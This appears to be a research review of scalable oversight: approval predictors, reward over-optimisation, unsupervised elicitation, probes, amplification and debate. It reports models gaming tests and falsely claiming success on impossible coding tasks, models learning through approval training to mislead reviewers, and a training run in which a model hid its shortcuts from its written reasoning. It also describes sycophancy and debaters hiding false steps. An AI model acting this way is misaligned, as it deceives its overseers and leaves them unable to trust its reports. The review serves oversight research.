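Another approach is to correct for what reviewers believed when they gave their verdicts, as Lang and colleagues did in their simulations. They represented a belief as probabilities over everything an AI system might have done, which is far more detail than people have in mind. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If a person praises the robot because she wrongly believes it has grasped the ball, a developer who knows why she praised it can reward actual grasping.

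In their model, a person cares about a fixed set of features, and each feature has a certain worth to her:

true value = sum of (amount of each feature present × its worth)

rating = sum of (amount of each feature she believes is present × its worth)

The developer wants to use the ratings to find how much each feature is worth. Lang and Forré proved that the developer can recover the true value when every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that people have at some point believed they were seeing.

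They illustrate this with security vulnerabilities in code. If the evaluator never detects a vulnerability, the developer cannot tell from her ratings how much she minds them. One detected case is enough to tell, provided the developer knows what she believed.

The same reasoning applies to the leaking pipeline. Suppose reviewers rate a clean pipeline with a 5-point gain at 5 and the leaking pipeline, which they believe is clean, at 12. Each point of gain is then worth 1, but the ratings don't determine the value of a leak, because the reviewers believed both pipelines were clean. Now suppose they see an obvious leak in another pipeline, realise that its reported gain is false, and rate it −20. A leak is therefore worth −20. The leaking pipeline has one leak and no real gain, so its corrected value is −20 instead of 12.

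The correction depends on correctly identifying what reviewers believed. If the developer had only the first two ratings and wrongly assumed that reviewers knew about the leak and the false gain when they gave the 12, the formula would imply that reviewers value a leak at +12. Their beliefs about the AI system also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences depended on how capable they thought the agent was.

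Even with the right beliefs, the method recovers only how much people mind a leak, so the developer still has to find out whether a new pipeline has one. Lang and Forré's theory assumes a known rule for finding which features are present. For a hidden flaw, that rule would have to do what the direct translator does.

Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large general-purpose model could replace an exact description of people's beliefs. The model's features could differ from people's, as long as a linear formula could convert them into people's features in a way that fits their beliefs. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it.

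### Drawing out knowledge without human labels

If training on human answers teaches a model to imitate human mistakes, a developer could try to do without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label examples as true or false and then trained it on its own labels. Their algorithm searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict, each from all the others. Two labels would contradict each other if, for example, they marked different answers to the same sum as true.

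The method worked about as well as training on correct answers. It reached 77.0% accuracy in checking solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels, and 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. On a third task, judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels.

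Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people averaged 60% on a sample of the test questions, while the model trained on its own labels reached about 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. This is good evidence that a model can reveal knowledge that people lack, because a perfect imitation of those five people would have scored about 60%. But the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could check every answer.

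The method finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Soundness is a much more natural concept, but reviewers' approval is natural too, and either can produce a consistent set of labels.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that need no labels, or only labels for an easier task, in cases where something stands out more than the truth. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of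 factual correctness.

Two other tests resemble the situation of a developer who screens technical work, most of which may be sound. Canavan and colleagues tried training sets in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. Only one method exceeded 75%, reaching 87% with the larger model but 67% with the smaller one. That method had learned from a different task, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

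In the other test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. Every method's confidence was almost as high for the political statements as for the mathematics. A developer who used such a method on a fuzzy research question might therefore get a confident answer even if the model had no relevant knowledge.

### Reading a model's internal states

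Several of these methods use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Earlier research cited in *MechELK* (2026) gives some reason to expect this activity to contain knowledge that the answer lacks. It found that "quirky" models retained the correct answers internally after researchers had trained them to give wrong ones.

Probes for truth are harder to interpret. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that models learn mostly from human writing, so these probes probably detect a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief. The two conflict when a flaw is hidden, because people believe the flawed work is correct. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes may instead reflect the model's own beliefs, which can also be wrong.

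One result suggests that models represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared a probe for truth with a probe for what people in a past era believed, and found that the two picked up almost unrelated signals. A developer would need this separation to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. However, the truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, or what people believe today, since people now know which of the old beliefs were false.

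Researchers need questions with known answers to score the results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also discards every question that the model normally gets wrong, because its aim is to recover knowledge that the model has clearly shown. Canavan and colleagues tested some probes that could only divide statements into two groups, so they used the correct answers to decide which group to call true. They warn that a method could fail without anyone noticing when nobody has the answers.

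None of these experiments tested a method on technical work with flaws that reviewers had missed. A developer could come closer to such a test by using old work whose flaws were discovered only after it was approved. The model's training would need to predate the discovery, since the model might otherwise recognize the flaw from its training data.

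## What changes when designs are chosen for predicted approval

A predictor that scores finished work can only rank what agents have already produced. It can do more damage if a developer uses it to pick a single design, or trains agents to produce designs that score well. Flaws that raise the score then become more common than they were in the agents' ordinary work, even though the predictor is the same.

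### Filtering a batch of designs

Suppose AI agents submit 2,000 designs without ever seeing the scores, and one reviewer judges each design. Reviewers approve 95% of sound designs, 40% of designs with visible flaws and 95% of designs with hidden flaws.

| Design | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| Has a visible flaw | 100 | 40 |
| Has a hidden flaw | 100 | 95 |
| All designs | 2,000 | 1,845 |

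The filter improves the batch by reducing the flawed share from 10% to 7.3%, but the share of flaws that are hidden rises from half to 70%. The number of hidden flaws falls slightly, and their share rises only because the filter removes most of the visible flaws.

If a second reviewer independently judges the approved designs, the share with flaws falls to 6.1%, and a third reviewer lowers it to 5.6%. More reviewers cannot bring it below 5.3%, the share that remains once every visible flaw is gone. A perfect approval predictor with a strict threshold reaches 5.3% in one step. Reviewers who then check the designs that passed object to 5% of them, the same rate as if every design were sound.

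### Picking the highest-scoring design

Suppose an agent builds 20 training pipelines and the developer keeps only the one with the highest predicted approval. On average, 5% of the agent's pipelines leak test data. A leak inflates the reported gain by more than any difference in gain between sound pipelines. The predictor scores larger gains higher because reviewers like them, so a leaking pipeline always outscores a sound one. The developer therefore gets a sound pipeline only if none of the 20 leaks. The chance of that is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the developer keeps a leaking pipeline 64% of the time.

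Trying more candidates makes the winner more likely to leak, from 23% of the time with five candidates to 92% with 50 and 99% with 100. The winner's score also keeps rising, which the developer would naturally take for progress.

All of this depends on the leak raising the score. If leaking and sound pipelines scored the same and the developer broke ties at random, the winner would leak 5% of the time however many candidates there were. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the general point with a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. That score still ranks outputs correctly, so picking the highest does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of output.

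A developer who suspects such errors can pick at random from all the pipelines that score above a threshold. If all 20 pass, the chosen pipeline has a 5% chance of leaking instead of 64%. But picking at random also discards any accurate information in the score about which sound pipeline is best.

### Training agents on the score

Training on the score changes what the agents produce in the first place. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the agent's original behaviour. With that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each possible output a new probability proportional to:

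old probability × exp(score / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets training change the agent more. If every leaking pipeline scores *d* higher than every sound one, training multiplies the odds of a leak by exp(*d*/β). If 5% of an agent's pipelines leaked before training, 12.5% will leak afterward when *d*/β is 1, 51% when it is 3 and 89% when it is 5. If *d* is zero, the share stays at 5%.

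A developer can apply weaker pressure of this kind without meaning to, for example by using approved pipelines as examples for the next generation of agents. Suppose reviewers approve 99% of leaking pipelines and 95% of sound ones, and each generation reproduces the approved mix. Even if no agent ever sees a score, the share of pipelines that leak rises from 5% to about 11% after 20 generations.

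Similar reasoning explains why chatbots trained on human feedback flatter their users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which people's preferences push a model toward flattery. According to *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, experiments that picked the best of several outputs confirmed the predicted direction.

### Over-optimised rewards

Researchers call the model that supplies the score in such training a reward model. An approval predictor would be one if developers trained agents on its output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the score lowers true quality. It describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained a language model against an imitation of the gold model. As the language model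 moved further from its original behaviour, its gold score rose and then fell. The rise followed the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of this distance.

In that experiment, the gold model was the judge and its judgments defined quality, so the decline came from the imitation's failure to copy them. The experiment did not test a judge with blind spots, because the gold model had none by definition. An approval predictor can mispredict the reviewers, and the reviewers can also be mistaken.

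New human verdicts can help correct mispredictions of approval. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. People would soon notice the frequent apologies and mark those responses down, and retraining the reward model on their verdicts could correct the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. Retraining would do even less about a leak that reviewers do not see, since they would approve the leaking pipelines again.

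The example of the uniformly high score shows that the survey goes too far in calling over-optimisation a "structural guarantee" when a simplified score stands in for a complicated goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites research from 2025 that found that, as selection gets stronger, true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall before it recovers. A developer who watches only the score cannot tell which of these is happening.

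### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will find errors in AI-made research harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because of optimisation pressure. An agent trained on human feedback learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers punish, so the mistakes it still makes are mostly ones they overlook. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on agents is greater, but they do not measure it.

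Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues. The style of a safety test written by an AI agent could therefore reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, and no reviewer would think to check for this. They cite no evidence that reviewers miss such mistakes more often than human ones.

Reviewers may hurry when agents produce research in large volumes. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, most developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, which partly supports this. The survey does not show how many more errors they miss as a result.

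There is better evidence that AI-made research is more alike. Agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, and so inherit the same biases. Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues found that models overlap considerably in what they notice or get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten depend on a theory that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%.

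AI research may come to rest on arguments that people cannot follow, though this is a prediction about future systems. Errors will probably also spread once agents design their own measures of safety, because a flaw in a measure affects all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce faulty work that looks successful, such as convincing but false proofs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and these figures include no comparison with people. The claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones therefore rests mostly on argument, although one experiment has tested the part about optimisation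 pressure.

### Training that made reviewers less accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared reviewers' accuracy before and after two models were trained for approval. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote short programs to solve set problems. Both tasks had known right answers, which the reviewers did not see.

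For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first observed reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the official set.

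That rule was in effect a handmade approval predictor. Its correlation with a reviewer's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between a reviewer's verdict and whether the program worked.

The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Reviewers could run the programs and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

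| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but reviewers approved their work more often. With one of the reward models for questions, reviewers were wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

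Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, yet the reviewer's own tests revealed errors only in the untrained model's program. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on their tests. When answering questions, it learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

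Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made models misleading.

### The dispute over that experiment

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the model answering questions had received only the opening of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they had no way to identify a right answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

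The critics reran the experiment that used general preferences. With the original setup, they too found that the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers, the other reward model for questions or the training on programs.

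The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward models to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long text. They said that many companies also shorten inputs in training, and that they themselves had never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. The critics objected that the paper did not mention these choices. They accepted that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but thought the reported effects were probably much too large.

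The critique makes the figures for questions a poor guide to ordinary training. The figures for programs are less doubtful, because the reward came from running real tests and most of the problem descriptions were complete, but they are based on only ten reviewers. Still, the disputed setup is relevant to an approval predictor, because a reviewer without the records of a dataset's origin is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. If neither the agent nor the scorer can check the facts, training can reward only what looks convincing.

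The rerun suggests that more information can reverse this. A developer would need to give the dataset records to the agent, the predictor, and the reviewers whose verdicts train the predictor.

### Later results with other rewards

Later experiments found the same broad pattern elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of a model's responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured also became more common. One was paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements, so a reviewer who checks each statement separately would find nothing wrong.

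*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger decline in a model trained on legal questions. Of 320 test questions, the model answered 141 correctly before training but not afterwards, and the reverse happened on only four. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the training score rose.

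These declines would show up in any test with known answers, but some harm does not lower average performance. *CriticHack* studied robots trained on a reward model that judges images. Training could make the robots both succeed more often and handle the wrong object more often. In a hypothetical example, a robot succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, drops the object in 45 and picks up the wrong one in five. After training, it might succeed in 75, drop the object in five and pick up the wrong one in 20. The reward model penalises dropping an object but not picking up the wrong one, so training replaces drops with both successes and wrong picks.

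The robot example is worse than the earlier filter, which slightly reduced the number of hidden flaws. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the overall success rate would see an improvement. *CriticHack* found that the reward model's good average accuracy concealed its weakness with wrong objects, so developers need to measure accuracy separately for each kind of flaw they know about.

### An accidental penalty at Google

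In October 2026, Google described how a penalty for taking shortcuts had changed what a model disclosed. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage with details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small, and no released model came from it.

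During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

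If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the number the model left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. The number it admitted fell by only about a tenth, so the 61% figure is not a drop in admitted shortcuts. Someone reading the reasoning at the end of training would still have found most of the shortcuts, but would have wrongly thought they were becoming rarer.

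Agents trained on predicted approval could change in the same way. If reviewers reject pipelines whose notes mention an overlap with the test data, an agent can raise its score by removing the overlap or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it is easier and keeps the inflated result.

Google's experience is only an analogy, however. The penalty targeted shortcuts directly and did not come from a model of reviewers' verdicts. No reviewers judged the solutions, so the results do not show whether people would have approved more flawed work. Google also identified the unmentioned shortcuts from the solutions themselves, so the flaws were not hidden from anyone who knew what to look for.

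## Predicting the verdict of a reviewer who has help

The predictors discussed so far learn from the verdicts of reviewers who work alone. A developer could instead train the same kind of predictor, with the same training penalty, on assisted verdicts, which reviewers give with help from AI.

Help could considerably increase the number of flawed artifacts that a perfect predictor stops. In the earlier example of 100 flawed artifacts, 20 had flaws that nobody noticed, so a perfect predictor with a threshold of 0.9 stopped only 80. Suppose that with help, half of the reviewers notice the flaws in 15 of those 20. Approval of those 15 falls to about 50%, and the predictor now stops 95 artifacts at the same threshold. It still passes the five whose flaws reviewers miss even with help.

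### Approval after long consideration

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to rate highest after long thought. These agents already depended on predicting a better verdict than people usually give. An action has to look good to both agent and overseer, so the less capable of the two limits how well the agent can perform. An agent playing chess would pass over a brilliant move if the overseer would still see no point in it after long thought.

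The ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so it drives. It would not cross if the overseer rated a collapse far lower than a needless detour. Approve-or-reject verdicts have the same weakness, because a rejection over a confusing label counts as much as one over a leak.

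Christiano suggested that the agent could learn the ratings from examples. The developer asks the overseer to rate some of the agent's proposals and trains an approval predictor on her answers.

The overseer still has to be capable enough to judge the agent. Christiano's answer was bootstrapping, in which the overseer consults the agent while she considers its proposals. With hours to spend and a model's help, she may be able to judge the work of a slightly better model. The developer trains the better model on her ratings, and it then helps her judge the next one.

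### One round on the leaking pipeline

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned bootstrapping into a training method called amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. For an approval predictor, one round on the leaking pipeline could go like this:

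1. The reviewer splits the review into questions. She asks whether the code does what its description claims, where each dataset came from, and whether any practice problem matches a test problem.
2. Copies of the model answer. The question about matching problems is still too large, so the reviewer splits it again, until each copy only has to say whether one practice problem and one test problem ask for the same program.
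3. The reviewer combines the answers. The model reports 700 matching pairs. She opens 20 of them, finds that 11 are real rewordings, and concludes that the 12-point gain means little.
4. The developer records her rejection as the assisted verdict, along with her questions and the answers.
5. The developer retrains the model to predict that verdict from the pipeline alone, and to answer the smaller questions better.

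Any programmer could compare two problems, but an unaided reviewer misses the leak because 20,000 practice problems and 150 test problems make 3 million pairs, too many to check by hand. People can label a few thousand pairs as examples for the model, which can then classify the rest. If it wrongly matches one pair in 10,000, there will be about 300 false matches, so the reviewer has to check a sample of the reported matches.

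In the next round, the model already predicts that the reviewer will find fault with pipelines that delete only exact copies, so she can spend her time on subtler questions. The model doesn't have to repeat her questions when it makes a prediction. Christiano and colleagues split questions into parts only to produce training data, and the trained model may reach its answer in a completely different way. This makes prediction fast, but in their experiments the model was always less accurate than the assisted process it learned to imitate. A developer could therefore reserve the full assisted review for artifacts where a mistake would have serious consequences.

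They also trained a second model to imitate the person's part of the work, choosing the smaller questions and combining the answers. This second model produced the training data for the first. On five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network, the second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the answers. Training by amplification was almost as fast as training directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples.

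A short program did the splitting in these experiments and no people took part, so the results do not show that reviewers could split up real technical work. Christiano and colleagues sketched how a person might compare two designs for a public transport system. The person would ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then split the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. They argued that the split does not have to be efficient, because the model can learn from any assisted answer that is a little better than its own.

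The help is only as good as the model's answers. A model trained on answers people could check may report what a reviewer would conclude instead of what it has detected, like the human simulator in the vault example. Splitting reduces this danger if it ends in questions that people can check.

### How debate works

Amplification relies on the reviewer to ask the right questions. If it never occurs to her that somebody might have reworded the test problems, no copy of the model will check for that. In debate, an opponent with a reason to find the flaw looks for it instead.

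*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two models. Both receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The models may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

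In a debate about the leaking pipeline, one model argues that the gain is real, and its opponent replies that a dataset contains reworded test problems. The first model points to the deletion step. The opponent answers that this step removes only exact copies, and shows the judge one practice problem and one test problem. The judge has not read the code and may never have heard of contamination, but she can see that the two problems are the same.

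Irving and colleagues used the theory of computation to estimate which problems each kind of training could solve, with a simple, reliable algorithm in place of the judge. A model that copies the judge's answers can solve only what she can work out herself, except that it can remove her unsystematic errors. A predictor of her unaided verdicts has the same limit. A model that searches for answers she can check can solve harder problems. With debate, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

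For example, suppose a model states how many primes there are below a million, which the judge cannot check by hand. The model also has to state how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, the model and the opponent disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

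The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both models play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. Human judges may refuse to give up a false belief, and the opposing model may be unable to refute it from premises they accept. If every reviewer is convinced that results from small models carry over to large ones, a debate could end with the same wrong verdict as an ordinary review. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing people who are less prone to this bias, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably.

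### The learned judge

Training models through debate takes far more debates than people could read. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed training another model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can measure its accuracy by having people judge the same debates. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe the judge in such methods as a person or a trusted model, for example one trained to predict human judgments.

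This learned judge is an approval predictor that reads the debate as well as the artifact. Approval prediction and scalable oversight are therefore layers of one system. Oversight improves the verdicts, and prediction makes it affordable to apply them to every artifact. A developer could use prediction twice:

| Predictor | What it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | The artifact and a debate about it | The verdict of a person who has read the debate |
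| Fast screen | The artifact alone | The verdict at the end of a debate |

Amplification has the same layers as debate, since the model that imitates the person's part of the work also predicts human decisions. The main difference is that in amplification a person, or a model imitating one, asks the questions that look for weaknesses, while in debate an opponent asks them and can be much better than people at finding flaws.

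A learned judge can add its own errors. If it learned from debates between weak models, it may mispredict how people would respond to debates between stronger ones. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues kept retraining their model of the person because the answers it received changed as the other model improved. AI judges also respond differently to arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made one AI judge more accurate and seemed to make another less accurate.

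Judges may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that experiments usually check whether judges reject flawed answers but seldom check whether they have found the real flaw. If judges reject the leaking pipeline because its code is untidy, the predictor learns to reject untidy code and will pass a tidy pipeline with the same leak. Developers should record the reason for each verdict and check it whenever they know what the flaw was.

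### Arguments that hide a false step

Debate fails if a dishonest model can put a false step where its opponent cannot find it. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that the claim is false. The dishonest model then splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent has to choose the interval where this is wrong, which means finding a factor, and no published method can do that in a practical amount of time for large enough numbers. The opponent loses even though it is right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in early experiments with debate.

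Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest model can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. The drawback, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is that the models have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large software change, that means documenting how and why every part works.

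Their newer version gives the two models different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, separately and in combination, but does not have to find a false one. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The models repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. At each stage, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it chose the right direction, and loses if it chose the wrong one.

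Suppose the prover's answer is that ten batches of practice problems are all clean, but one contains reworded test problems and neither model can identify which. The estimator can give each batch a 90% chance of being clean while rejecting the claim that all ten are. The prover has to choose a batch to challenge at random, and will probably choose a clean one. The estimator's probability for that batch is only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains little from the challenge. If the prover hides the problem the same way at the next level, the error can shrink to about one point.

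This protects the judge from false arguments, but it can defeat true ones that are too delicate. The guarantee for an honest prover requires a stable argument, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics have to discredit a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that ten batches are all clean fails if any one is not, so ρ is 10.

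An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. Three levels are enough to divide a dataset into 1,000 batches, and the guaranteed reward is then 1/256 if ρ is 4 but 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, a much weaker training signal. The defender of a clean pipeline might therefore do better with several separate tests that still support the result if one of them is faulty. The method rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

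An early version of their main proof relied on a mistaken definition of stability, which they corrected in a July 2026 revision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol with guarantees for a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what its opponent does.

### Errors that build up

The prover-estimator proof assumes the human judgment at the end of the debate is correct. In practice, people and models will get some of the small questions wrong, and those mistakes can make the larger answers wrong. Suppose each answer depends on three smaller ones that all have to be right, and 95% of the smallest answers are right. At the next level, 86% are right, then 63%, then 25%. Christiano and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

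The reviewer can limit the damage by asking each question more than once. If she takes the majority answer of three copies of the model and their errors are independent, accuracy rises from 95% to about 98% at the next level and to more than 99% at the one after. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different developers also share some. The reviewer can also withhold her verdict when the answers conflict, much as the program that split the questions in the amplification experiments returned a question mark.

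*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out what a person can rely on when questioning a single model. Its guarantees require knowing, for each use, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it passes all five about three times in 10,000. If the flaw is hidden, however, the chance of passing each check could be close to 100%, and a developer would have no easy way to find out.

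*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a few wrong judgments can lead to a large error in what a model learns. A low average error rate for the learned judge is therefore not enough, since its errors could cluster on one kind of artifact.

### Judgment calls and related evidence

Some sub-questions are themselves judgment calls. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each sub-question clearly and correctly, but experts may still disagree about many parts of a fuzzy task. If a reviewer misjudges how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, every conclusion that relies on the experiment may be wrong too.

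They accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research. They suggest finding out by giving non-experts tasks that experts can check, then measuring how much each method of help improves the non-experts' verdicts. Completed research that a model has never seen could serve the same purpose.

Debate may also favour answers that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of guessing the next word in a document. A model may identify the most likely word from thousands of small patterns that it cannot explain. If it has a simpler argument for another word, training through debate could teach it to give that word instead. Similarly, an experienced engineer who senses that a design will fail could lose a debate if they cannot explain why.

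Combining the answers is another problem. In the leaking pipeline, one confirmed leak is enough to reject the reported gain. But an overall judgment of a model's safety may depend on dozens of studies, each changing the odds a little. Irving and colleagues suggested having one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the effects of each piece of evidence can simply be added together, but they were unsure whether it works in general.

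Evidence from studies that share methods or assumptions cannot simply be added together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be related even if no two of them are. Suppose each of three experiments has a 50% chance of being wrong, and any two look independent. If all three were independent, the chance that all were wrong would be one in eight. But if a common cause ensures that the number of wrong experiments is always one or three, the chance is one in four. A reviewer who compared the experiments two at a time would not discover this connection.

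Prover-estimator debate partly handles related evidence, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of sub-claims. But ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. The method also needs a fixed rule for deriving the conclusion from the sub-claims, and a fuzzy question may have no such rule.

Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to select a few key studies, which would make the evidence easier to combine but would require trust in the agent's selection. They also propose having agents run a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People would have less to read, but if the original studies all made the same mistake,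 the new ones could repeat it.

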